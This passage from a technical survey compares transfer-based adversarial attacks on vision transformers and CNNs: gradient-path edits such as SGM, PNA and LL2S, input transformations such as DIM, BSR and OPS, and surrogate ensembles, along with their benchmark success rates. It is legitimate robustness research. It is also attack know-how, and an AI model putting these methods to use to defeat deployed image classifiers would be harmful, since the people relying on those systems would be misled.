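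TGR's success rate against PiT is 49.5% in the original paper, 55.7% in the rerun and 61.3% in the benchmark. The same attack with the same kind of surrogate therefore varies by 12 points between papers, more than most of the improvements that later papers claim over it. Only comparisons within a single protocol can rank these methods. In the benchmark, all three are well behind LL2S, which reaches 85.8% on the transformers and 84.3% on the CNNs. LL2S achieves this mainly by altering how the surrogate processes the image, for example by making the attention sparser and shuffling the heads.

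## Changing how signals pass through the surrogate

Much of the benefit of the gradient edits above seems to come from shifting weight between the routes a gradient can take through the surrogate. The attacks in this section change those routes on purpose. The older ones alter only the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same but its gradient changes. Two attacks from 2025 also alter the forward pass, which in effect gives the attacker a slightly different network at every iteration.

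If attention gradients mostly reflect quirks of the surrogate, removing them should improve transfer. But any disturbance of the surrogate may reduce overfitting, as dropout does in ordinary training, and attention may have little to do with any improvement.

### Four routes through each block

Written as one equation, with att and mlp for the attention and MLP branches including their layer normalisation, the output of a transformer block is

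$$z_{out}=z+\mathrm{att}(z)+\mathrm{mlp}\big(z+\mathrm{att}(z)\big).$$

If $g_{out}$ is the gradient arriving from the next deeper block, and $J_a$ and $J_m$ are the Jacobians of the two branches, the chain rule gives

$$g_{in}=(I+J_a^\top)(I+J_m^\top)\,g_{out}=g_{out}+J_a^\top g_{out}+J_m^\top g_{out}+J_a^\top J_m^\top g_{out}.$$

Each of these four terms corresponds to a route through the block: around both branches, through attention only, through the MLP only, and through both. A model with 12 blocks therefore has $4^{12}$ routes, or about 17 million.

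In ViT-B/16, the gradient starts at the class token and reaches the image patches only through attention. A gradient path that bypasses attention in all 12 blocks ends at the class token's learned starting value, which the attacker can't change. An attack on this model can therefore weaken the attention branches but can't remove all of them.

### The Skip Gradient Method

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the gradient by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 whenever it passes through a branch:

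$$g_{in}=(I+\gamma J_a^\top)(I+\gamma J_m^\top)\,g_{out}$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, the four routes have weights of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36. These weights multiply from block to block, as they do under TGR's scaling.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed the method for ResNets in *Skip Connections Matter*. They crafted adversarial images on ResNet-18 with I-FGSM, sending the gradient either through or around each of the last three residual modules, which are the convolutional counterpart of the branches. Sending the gradient around the last two modules raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 52.52% to 62.10%.

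Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended SGM to transformers, where it helps less. With ViT-B as the surrogate and $\gamma=0.6$, it raised the average success of PGD on ten targets from 12.0% to 15.6%. Against Visformer, success rose from 7.3% to 10.5% with ViT-B as the surrogate, and from 8.8% to 22.1% with ResNet-50. SGM added only 1.8 points to TGR, half of what it added to PGD, as one would expect if TGR already has some of the same effect.

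When Wang, Mo and colleagues gave the two branches separate factors, transfer was highly sensitive to the attention factor. They also found that the best $\gamma$ depends mainly on the surrogate and hardly on the target, so an attacker can tune it on models they own. In theory, they proved only that some $\gamma$ below 1 improves one measure of transferability for a two-dimensional classifier with a single residual block.

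Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) report a far larger effect in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, SGM fooled other transformers 52.3% of the time, compared with 27.0% for plain I-FGSM. They apparently halved only the MLP gradients. This is hard to reconcile with TGR's ablation, where editing the MLP gradient alone added about one point, although TGR's baseline attack already uses momentum.

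### Pay No Attention

SGM weakens the attention branch as a whole. Wei and colleagues cut only one part of it, the gradient of the attention map. In one head, the output is $Z'=A\,(ZW_V)$, where $A$ is the attention map and $ZW_V$ are the values. By the product rule, a small change in the input tokens $Z$ changes the output by

$$dZ'=A\,(dZ\,W_V)+(dA)\,(ZW_V).$$

The left term is the effect through the values, and the right term is the effect through the attention weights. The Pay No Attention (PNA) attack sets $dA=0$ in the backward pass, which treats the attention map as constant. The forward pass still recomputes the map at each iteration.

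Suppose a token gives weight 0.8 to a patch with value 2 and weight 0.2 to a patch with value −1, so its output is 1.4. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.08. Raising the first patch's attention score by 0.1 moves about 0.016 of the weight from the second patch to the first, which raises the output by about 0.048. PNA keeps only the first of these effects.

To justify this, Wei and colleagues split the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight ways of keeping or cutting the attention gradient in each group, running I-FGSM on 2,000 images. Success on the black-box models fell as they kept more of the gradient, from 42.47% with none of it to 29.92% with all of it. Their later ablation reports the same 42.47% but gives 26.97% for the attack with the full gradient, so cutting the attention gradient raises success by between 12 and 16 percentage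 points.

They attribute the gain to two things. Attention is highly specific to each model, and cutting its gradient reduces interactions between patches, which earlier work had linked to poor transfer. Their own results cast doubt on the second reason. One of their baselines, the Interaction-Reduced attack, penalises such interactions directly, yet it averaged only 27.1% over eight transformer targets, compared with 26.2% for plain I-FGSM. However, it was designed for convolutional networks and may need different settings for ViTs.

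A numerical fault could also make attention gradients misleading. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that large attention scores can cause floating-point underflow in the softmax, which gives a false gradient and weakens white-box attacks. But underflow probably doesn't explain PNA's success, because underflow typically turns small numbers into zeros, and PNA sets the whole attention gradient to zero.

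### PatchOut and the size of the noise

Wei and colleagues combined PNA with PatchOut, which applies the perturbation to a random subset of patches at each iteration. In a preliminary experiment they optimised the noise on ten random patches at a time and stacked the results. The stacked noise fooled seven other transformers more often than noise optimised on the whole image. The full method uses 130 of the 196 patches and maximises

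$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+M\odot\delta),y)+\lambda\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the mask $M$ is 1 on the selected patches and 0 elsewhere. The second term, with $\lambda=0.1$, rewards larger noise. They tried subsets from 10 patches to all 196, and 130 worked best. With very few patches, ten iterations are too short to build a strong perturbation.

Their ablation with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate gives these success rates (in %):

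| Components | Transformers | Standard CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| Norm term | 37.8 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| PatchOut and norm term | 48.8 | 24.6 | 14.7 |
| PNA and norm term | 49.7 | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

PNA is the strongest single component, but the norm term, which only favours larger noise, is nearly as strong. Dong and colleagues worried that the gain from momentum might also come from larger noise. The same might be true of some of PNA's gain, if cutting the attention gradient makes the signs of the update steadier.

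PatchOut adds only two points on standard CNNs when used alone, but eight when added to the norm term and 14 when added to PNA and the norm term together. This is probably because the norm term keeps the noise growing in pixels that PatchOut leaves out. Under PatchOut alone, pixels outside the selected patches have no gradient and don't change, so a pixel changes in about 6.6 of the ten iterations on average. The norm term gives those pixels a tiny gradient pointing away from the clean image, which the sign update turns into a full step. PatchOut's weak result on its own may therefore be due more to its smaller noise than to any weakness of random patches.

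### Virtual Dense Connection

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, scaled down the gradient of each ViT component in turn and found that skip connections influence transfer the most. Their method, VDC, leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it adds virtual connections that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and MLPs directly to earlier blocks. They report that VDC improves on earlier attacks by 8.2% for transfer between ViTs and by 7.2% for transfer from ViTs to CNNs.

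VDC fits well with SGM, since both favour short gradient paths. It fits less well with PNA, which discards the attention gradients that VDC passes on. If those gradients were mostly harmful, spreading them to more blocks should have made transfer worse.

### Forward Propagation Refinement

FPR, from Ren and colleagues, has two parts. Attention Map Diversification (AMD) replaces the attention map $A$ in selected blocks with

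$$A'=\mathrm{softmax}(A\odot M),$$

where each entry of $M$ is a random number between $1-d$ and $1+d$. For ViT-B they use $d=25$, so the factors range from −24 to 26, and they apply AMD in five blocks: 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11, counting from zero.

AMD erases most of the original attention pattern and, in rows where attention was concentrated, replaces it with a random one. Each row of $A$ has 197 weights that already add up to one, so they average about 0.005. Multiplying a weight of that size by 26 gives only 0.13, so a row of such weights is nearly even after the second softmax. But if a single token holds half the weight, a factor of 26 gives it nearly all the weight after that softmax, and a factor of −24 leaves it with almost none.

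Ren and colleagues point out that the gradient through $A$ also shrinks, because the derivative of a softmax vanishes when its outputs are close to 0 or 1. The gradient shrinks in the nearly even rows too, where each derivative is about 0.005 and the random factor can raise it to at most 0.13. AMD therefore includes a partial version of PNA.

The other part of FPR, Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), applies to every attention and MLP branch. At iteration $t$ it replaces the branch's output $E_t$ with

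$$\hat E_t=\eta\,\hat E_{t-1}+s\,E_t,$$

with $\eta=0.3$ and $s=0.8$ for ViT-B. Ren and colleagues argue that this stabilises the embeddings, which can contain errors while the attack is still near a poor local optimum. But it also changes the gradient. The stored term from earlier iterations is a constant in the backward pass, so the gradient through the branch shrinks by the factor $s$. If MTE acts before the skip connection is added, as the description suggests, its backward pass is that of SGM with $\gamma=0.8$. Running SGM with that factor would show how much the stored embeddings contribute.

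Their ablation with ViT-B as the surrogate gives these average success rates (in %):

| Attack | Six other transformers | Six CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Dropout in AMD's five blocks | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| MTE | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| AMD | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| AMD and MTE (FPR) | 84.7 | 83.8 |

AMD's effect depends heavily on which blocks it acts on. When it acts on all 12, success drops to 34.1% on transformers and 47.0% on CNNs, which is worse than MI-FGSM. With the same number of blocks chosen at random, FPR reaches 67.7% and 70.7%, well below MTE alone. Ren and colleagues suggest starting from block 0, applying AMD every three to five blocks, and then swapping each block for its neighbours to see what transfers best. An attacker needs other models to run this search. If the search used the same models as the final test, the published rates are probably too high.

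The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides some support for this. With a ViT surrogate, FPR's success rate is 54.6% on PiT and 71.0% on Swin, compared with 73.0% and 88.5% in the original FPR paper. TGR's success rate falls much less between the same two papers, from 63.8% to 61.3% on PiT and from 81.1% to 75.1% on Swin.

### LL2S and its five operations

LL2S, from *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, starts from the observation that a ViT does much more computation than it needs. Its accuracy on clean images hardly falls when half the tokens or half the attention weights are missing, and it stays high without 30–50% of the heads or MLP neurons. An attacker can therefore disturb the surrogate quite heavily without destroying what it has learned about images. LL2S does this with five operations, and the paper tests each one on its own:

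- *Attention sparsity* multiplies a random share of the attention scores by zero before the softmax. Transfer rises with the share and then falls, with a peak that depends on the target. White-box success stays high up to a share of 0.4.
- *Head permutation* shuffles the attention maps among the heads but leaves the values in place, so a head weights its values with another head's map. More shuffling generally helps, but shuffling all heads in half the layers is too much.
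- *Clean-token regularisation* adds tokens from the unperturbed image to each block. A share of 0.3 to 0.5 works best.
- *A ghost mixture-of-experts* replaces the MLP with the average of up to five copies, each with different neurons switched off at random. More copies help, and the best share of missing neurons is 0.3.
- *Robust tokens* are extra tokens that the attacker trains to lower the surrogate's loss on perturbed images. The attack then has to fool a surrogate that resists it.

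As printed, attention sparsity sets scores to zero, but a token with a score of zero still receives some attention. With scores of 3, 1 and −2, the last token gets 0.6% of the attention, but setting its score to zero raises this to 4.2%. The operation removes strong preferences as well as weak ones, so it may flatten attention more than it sparsifies it.

Robust tokens have the most detailed results. With ViT as the surrogate, MI-FGSM has an average success rate of 54.1%, and adding 400 tokens trained separately for each image raises this to 68.3%. A single set of 400 tokens shared by all images raises it slightly more, to 69.8%. But ten shared tokens reduce it to 21.9%, so adding tokens doesn't help by itself. Using 400 extra tokens also takes much more computation, because they triple the length of the sequence and make each attention map about nine times larger.

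At every iteration, LL2S chooses which operations to apply by sampling from a table that holds a probability for each operation in each block. It updates the table with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward, and uses the surrogate's loss as the reward. This loss is a questionable guide to transfer because attacks already fool the surrogate nearly every time. Ten iterations also provide little data for learning so many probabilities. The paper doesn't compare the learned choices with random ones or remove one operation at a time from the full attack, so it's unclear whether the learning contributes anything.

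### The methods under one protocol

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues tests these attacks with a ViT surrogate, apart from SGM, which it runs on ResNet-50. There, SGM raises the success of MI-FGSM from 14.5% to 18.9% on ViT and from 28.1% to 41.9% on Swin. The benchmark also includes SAPR (Self-Attention Patches Restructure), which randomly reorders the tokens before each attention layer. These are the average black-box rates (in %) with ViT as the surrogate:

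| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four CNNs | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 37.9 |
| SAPR | 49.2 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 38.5 |
| VDC | 51.6 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 41.8 |
| FPR | 56.6 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 44.5 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 57.7 |

For comparison, *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs* reports 39.4% on ResNet-50 for MI-FGSM, with averages of 49.5% on the same four CNNs and 45.8% on the three transformers. All the attacks in the table improve on these figures. LL2S loses its large lead on the adversarially trained defence, where it reaches 44.5% and the other four attacks range from 42.9% to 46.4%.

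FPR leads VDC by nine points on CNN targets but trails it by more than four on transformers. A paper that tested only CNNs could therefore report the opposite ranking from one that tested only transformers.

### Attention gradients or added randomness

PNA and SGM improve transfer without randomness, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't always help. FPR with AMD in randomly chosen blocks did worse than MTE alone, and dropout in AMD's five blocks gained only about four points on transformers.

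Ren and colleagues ran the most informative control, restricting several attacks to the same five blocks of ViT-B. MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 50.9%. PNA, which cuts the attention gradient completely in those blocks, raised this to 60.6%, while AMD reached 80.3%. AMD removes less of the attention gradient than PNA, so its 20-point lead over PNA must come mostly from its changes to the forward pass. TGR and GNS, which change only the backward pass, reached about 63%.

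PNA's ten-point gain suggests that attention gradients transfer badly, at least in this model, but it's less clear whether this is true of attention in general. In the same paper, PNA with PatchOut beats MI-FGSM by 17.9 points when the surrogate is ViT-B, but by only 4.2 when it is DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe. TGR gained 15 points on DeiT-B, so a larger improvement was possible. The gain from cutting attention gradients therefore seems to depend on how the surrogate was trained, perhaps as much as on its design. Comparing the attention gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-B on the same images would test this more directly than comparing success rates.

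SAPR is evidence that randomness helps, since it disturbs the order of the tokens without deliberately cutting any gradient and still does slightly better than PNA with PatchOut. LL2S, with the most varied disturbances, does best. But a random change to the forward pass both gives the attacker a different network and makes that network vary between iterations, much like an ensemble of surrogates. Using the same random matrix in AMD for all ten iterations would separate these effects. If transfer stayed at 80%, the benefit would come from attacking a ViT whose attention no longer follows its usual pattern, not from the variation.

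## Averaging gradients over transformed images

Random changes to the surrogate's forward pass give the attacker a slightly different network at every iteration. Altering the image before it enters the surrogate has much the same effect, and it works on any architecture because it leaves the network unchanged.

### How an altered image stands in for another model

Let $T$ be a transformation such as a small shift. Shifting an image and then classifying it with $f$ is itself a way to turn images into class scores, so the combination $f\circ T$ is also a classifier. If the shift doesn't change what the picture shows, this new classifier is about as accurate as $f$, but its gradient at a given image is different. Lin and colleagues called this model augmentation. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that works on average over a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations:

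$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x')),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

In practice the attacker draws $N$ transformations at each iteration and averages their gradients,

$$\bar g_t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(T_i(x_t)),y),$$

and MI-FGSM uses $\bar g_t$ in place of its single gradient. Backpropagation also runs through the transformation. For a shift, it moves the gradient back by the same number of pixels, so that the gradients of all the copies line up.

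Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +2.0 for the original image, but −0.6, −0.9, +0.3 and −0.8 for four transformed copies. The average over the four copies is −0.5, so the attack lowers the pixel, whereas MI-FGSM would have raised it in its first iteration. The large positive value depended on the exact image and might not appear in another network.

Every imitated model has the same weights as $f$, so none can respond to a feature that $f$ never learned. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) gives a more formal argument that the imitation should work anyway. It defines the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss on the data. The surrogate and target both classify well, so both losses are small and the target must lie near the surrogate. Sampling other models near the surrogate should then help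 against the target. But on this definition, two classifiers with equal average loss are at distance zero even if their gradients have nothing in common. Models that are close in this sense needn't share adversarial examples, so the case for these attacks has to rest on experiments.

### Resizing and padding

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM). At each iteration, with probability 0.5, DIM resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 329 by 329 and places it at random within a 330 by 330 frame padded with zeros. Otherwise it uses the unaltered image. Xie and four of the co-authors had already used random resizing and padding as a defence, since adversarial noise often stops working after such changes. They reasoned that noise that still worked after them should transfer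 better. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but adversarial examples made with resizing and padding transferred best.

DIM raised the success rate of I-FGSM on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and that of MI-FGSM from 36.6% to 63.9%, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 15.

DIM computes only one gradient per iteration. Xie and colleagues point out that they take no expectation within an iteration, whereas *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes DIM as optimising an expected loss over transformed inputs. The two descriptions are compatible because the gradient from one randomly transformed copy is a noisy estimate of the average gradient, and momentum adds up ten such estimates over the attack.

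### Random changes in the frequency domain

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, argued that transformations such as scaling don't imitate a wide enough range of models. They worked with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the outlines to fine ones that carry detail. They found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each wave differs markedly between networks. Their attack, SSM (Spectrum Simulation Method), therefore varies these strengths at random:

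$$T(x)=\mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16, and each entry of $M$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Ignoring the noise, a wave of strength 200 ends up between 100 and 300. SSM averages the gradients of 20 such copies at each iteration.

Averaging 20 gradients would probably help with many transformations, so a useful control applies the same random noise and factors directly to the pixels. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this lowered average success by 15 points. Splitting the image into small blocks before the DCT also weakened the attack, and a single DCT over the full image worked best. The kind of transformation therefore matters as well as the averaging, perhaps because changing one frequency component alters the whole image coherently, while random factors on single pixels only add speckle.

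### Shuffled and rotated blocks

Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) disrupts the layout of the image. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) cut the image into a two-by-two grid of blocks, shuffle them, rotate each by up to 24 degrees and fill the gaps with zeros. Like SSM, BSR averages 20 gradients per iteration.

"Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation" (BSR) starts from heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a classifier's decision. (These "attention heatmaps" are unrelated to self-attention and also exist for CNNs.) An adversarial image often produces different heatmaps on the surrogate and the target, which the paper suggests may limit transfer. Shuffling the image's blocks changes the surrogate's heatmap, so a perturbation that works on many shuffled copies should depend less on any one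 heatmap. The paper's direct evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which look more alike across two models under BSR than under other attacks.

BSR is a loose fit for the idea of model augmentation, because Inception-v3 classifies only about 86.8% of the shuffled images correctly. More disruption adds variety but also makes the imitated models worse. Consistent with this trade-off, transfer in the ablations improved as the maximum rotation angle rose to 24 degrees and then declined, and cutting the image into more than three by three blocks reduced it. Using more than 20 copies brought little further gain.

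### Sampling operators and perturbations

Guo and colleagues' attack, Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS), uses a much larger set of transformations. Its basic operators are common data augmentations, Lin and colleagues' scaling of pixel values, and DIM's resizing and padding. OPS chains up to four of these operators at random, with equal numbers of chains of each length.

It also adds random noise to the image before applying an operator. The noise has a maximum size between 0.5 and 3 times the perturbation budget, so it can change a pixel value by up to 48, twice the range of variance tuning. At each iteration OPS draws $N_e$ noise patterns $\delta_i$ and, for each of them, $N_p$ operators $T_{ij}$. It then averages over all the combinations and the unaltered image:

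$$\bar g_t=\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(T_{ij}(x_t+\delta_i)),y)}{N_eN_p+1}$$

Each iteration therefore requires $N_eN_p+1$ gradients. With the default five noise patterns and five operators, that is 26 per iteration, or 260 for the whole attack. The largest setting in the paper uses 30 of each and requires 901 per iteration, or 9,010 in total, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) combines OPS with a newer optimiser but keeps the same loop and number of gradients.

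### From ResNet-50 to ViT

Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate for all four attacks. The table gives their percentage success rates on the four transformer targets. It also includes results for the Diversity Ensemble Method (DEM), which averages the gradients of several DIM-like copies with different resizing factors.

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
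| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| DIM | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| DEM | 48.2 | 63.5 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| SSM | 50.7 | 68.3 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| BSR | 54.3 | 79.9 | 89.3 | 84.7 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), an early large-scale study, found that adversarial examples don't readily transfer between CNNs and transformers. With OPS, however, examples made on an ordinary convolutional surrogate fool a plain ViT nine times out of ten, which shows that the earlier low rates were due more to the attacks of the time than to a fixed limit on transfer between the architectures.

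The difference in architecture still matters. ViT is the hardest standard model to fool for every attack in the table. BSR fools the three other CNNs 94.4% of the time on average, 40 points more often than ViT. Under OPS this gap shrinks to eight points, partly because success on the CNNs can't rise much further. It seems that a convolutional surrogate can produce perturbations that work on ViT, but finding them takes more variety and computation than finding ones that work on another CNN.

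### What the extra gradients buy

The attacks in the table need very different amounts of computation. DIM uses one gradient per iteration, while SSM and BSR use 20 in their standard settings. The benchmark's tables don't show how many OPS used, because the settings of each attack are given only in the published code, but the number was probably large. In their own tests of OPS, with the smaller ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Guo and colleagues got 58.7% on ViT with the default 26 gradients per iteration and 76.3% with 901. Four other transformation attacks tested in both papers, including BSR, have success rates on ViT between 4 and 13 points higher in the benchmark. A similar increase would bring the 901-gradient result for OPS close to the benchmark's 90.6%, but would leave the default result far below it.

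None of these papers runs DIM, SSM, BSR and OPS with the same number of gradients. The tests by Guo and colleagues come closest, since variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) and BSR have standard settings that cost about as much as the default version of OPS:

| Attack on ResNet-18 | Gradients per iteration | ViT (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 28.3 | 59.1 |
| BSR | 20 | 41.1 | 75.6 |
| OPS, 5 × 5 | 26 | 58.7 | 82.1 |
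| OPS, 10 × 10 | 101 | 71.2 | 89.9 |
| OPS, 30 × 30 | 901 | 76.3 | 93.6 |

OPS leads BSR by almost 18 points on ViT with nearly equal computation, so its advantage doesn't come only from computing more gradients. Increasing the number of gradients from 26 to 101 adds another 12.5 points, but the next 800 add only five.

The ranking of attacks changes when they average few gradients. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DIM and DEM do better than OPS at comparable running times. They explain that a small random sample of operators often misses DIM's resizing, which works better than most of the others. Before OPS existed, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that DIM beats its early successors when every transformation attack gets the same number of copies. In the benchmark, DEM comes within 2.5 points of SSM on ViT, so much of SSM's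 apparent lead over DIM may come from averaging several copies.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, controlled more strictly for computation. They compared each attack that averages gradients over altered inputs, including variance tuning, with a plain baseline that used the same alterations and the same number of gradients. The baselines did better. The benefit of variance tuning therefore seems to come from averaging over noisy copies, and its correction term adds nothing.

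Another experiment limited every attack to one altered copy per iteration, over 100 iterations. The best combination added random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation (much as PatchOut does), and applied DIM and translation. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of only 8, it fooled ViT-B on 50.5% of images. It needed 100 gradients, half as many as BSR or SSM. The images and model weights differ from the benchmark's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that an attacker can vary the alterations across many single-gradient iterations instead of averaging gradients over many copies in each.

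Li and colleagues found that combining more kinds of transformation generally improved transfer. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023), in *The Ultimate Combo*, also found that adding augmentations mostly improved transfer or left it unchanged. The exceptions in Li and colleagues' tests were scaling and mixing in other images, which made their best combination slightly worse. They suspect that the altered images no longer resembled anything the surrogate had learned to classify, the same trade-off as in BSR.

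The amount of computation matters less to a real attacker than it does in a fair comparison, because computing even 9,010 gradients requires no queries to the target.

### Transformations on a ViT surrogate

DIM, SSM and BSR were developed and tuned on CNNs, and early results with transformer surrogates were less encouraging. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* tested DIM on DeiT surrogates, but got significantly higher success rates by also attacking predictions made from the intermediate blocks. One common explanation is that a transformation designed around the properties of CNNs mostly imitates other CNNs.

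A plausible explanation is that shifting an image by five pixels mostly just shifts a CNN's features, but changes the content of every patch in a ViT while the position embeddings stay fixed. The same transformation may then be mild for a CNN but drastic for a ViT. If so, the transformation strengths that researchers chose on Inception-v3 could easily be wrong for a ViT, even if the transformations themselves are useful.

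Later results don't show a general weakness. Li and colleagues ran their best combination on ten surrogates and measured how accurately the nine other models classified the resulting images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM (%) | Combined transformations and momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| VGG-19 | 91.2 | 48.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 93.7 | 58.6 |
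| ViT-B | 90.3 | 32.7 |
| DeiT-B | 90.3 | 36.6 |
| Swin-B | 94.8 | 45.2 |

ViT-B gains slightly more than ResNet-50, and all three transformers gain more than VGG-19 or Inception-v3. Some of the improvement comes from momentum, and each surrogate faces a slightly different set of targets, but the transformers show no sign of benefiting less than the convolutional networks. Frequency changes also work on a ViT surrogate. In the ablation by Zhu and colleagues, averaging over 20 frequency-altered copies added more than 11 points to their attack on ViT-B/16.

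The surrogate's training can matter more than its architecture. *The Scissors Effect* reports that input transformations, especially resizing, make transfer worse when the surrogate is adversarially robust.

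## Attacking several surrogates at once

Transforming the image does not change the surrogate's weights, but an attacker can obtain networks with different weights by downloading several trained classifiers. A perturbation that fools all of them probably depends less on the quirks of any single one.

With surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_N$, the basic ensemble attack replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM with a weighted sum,

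$$\bar g_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_i(x_t),y),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are at least zero and add up to one. The plain version gives every surrogate the weight $1/N$, and it already helps a lot. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 fools the four transformer targets 22.8% of the time on average. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates raises this to 54.4%, at four gradients per iteration instead of one.

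### Fusing probabilities, logits or losses

The formula above averages the surrogates' losses. An attacker can also combine the surrogates earlier, by averaging their predicted probabilities or their logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax. Let $p_i$ be the probability that surrogate $f_i$ gives to the correct label, and $l_i$ its vector of logits. Fusing probabilities, logits and losses means maximising, in that order,

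$$-\log\sum_i w_i\,p_i,\qquad -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}_y\Big(\sum_i w_i\,l_i\Big),\qquad -\sum_i w_i\log p_i .$$

The choice changes how much influence each surrogate has on the next step. Suppose there are two classes and two surrogates with equal weights. The current image has fooled one surrogate, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.2, but the other still gives it 0.9. Call the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one the surrogate's margin. The fused loss rises as either margin falls, at these rates:

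| Fusion | Surrogate not yet fooled | Surrogate already fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Logits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Losses | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Loss fusion weights the surrogate it has already fooled eight times as heavily as the other, while logit fusion weights both equally. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) credits Dong and colleagues with the finding that fusing logits works best, and this equal weighting may be part of the reason.

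### Correcting for disagreement between surrogates

Surrogates often disagree about which way to move a pixel, and the average hides how much. SVRE, from *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), tries to reduce the variance of gradients across models. At each iteration it computes the average gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$. A working copy $\tilde x$ of the image then takes several inner steps. For each one, SVRE picks a surrogate $k$ at random and uses

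$$\tilde g=\nabla\mathcal{L}(f_k(\tilde x),y)-\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(f_k(x_t),y)-g^{ens}\big].$$

The bracket is the difference between surrogate $k$'gradient and the average gradient at the start of the inner loop. Suppose the gradients of four surrogates at one pixel are +3, −1, 0 and +2, so the average is +1. If SVRE picks the first surrogate, and its gradient at the working copy is +2.6, the corrected value is 2.6 − 2 = +0.6. Without the correction, this step would mostly reflect that one surrogate. After the inner loop, SVRE updates the real image with the accumulated gradient. The correction comes from SVRG, a training method that also inspired variance tuning, which applies the correction across nearby inputs instead.

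Two later attacks change the weights $w_i$ during the attack. AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), weights each surrogate by how much it contributes to the attack and adds a filter that reduces disparity between the surrogates' gradients. SMER (Stochastic Mini-batch black-box attack with Ensemble Reweighting) crafts perturbations on the surrogates separately and sets the weights with reinforcement learning.

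With four transformer surrogates, Cao and colleagues found that SVRE took about nine times as much computation as the plain ensemble, AdaEA almost six times as much and SMER more than 18 times as much.

### Several surrogates from one network

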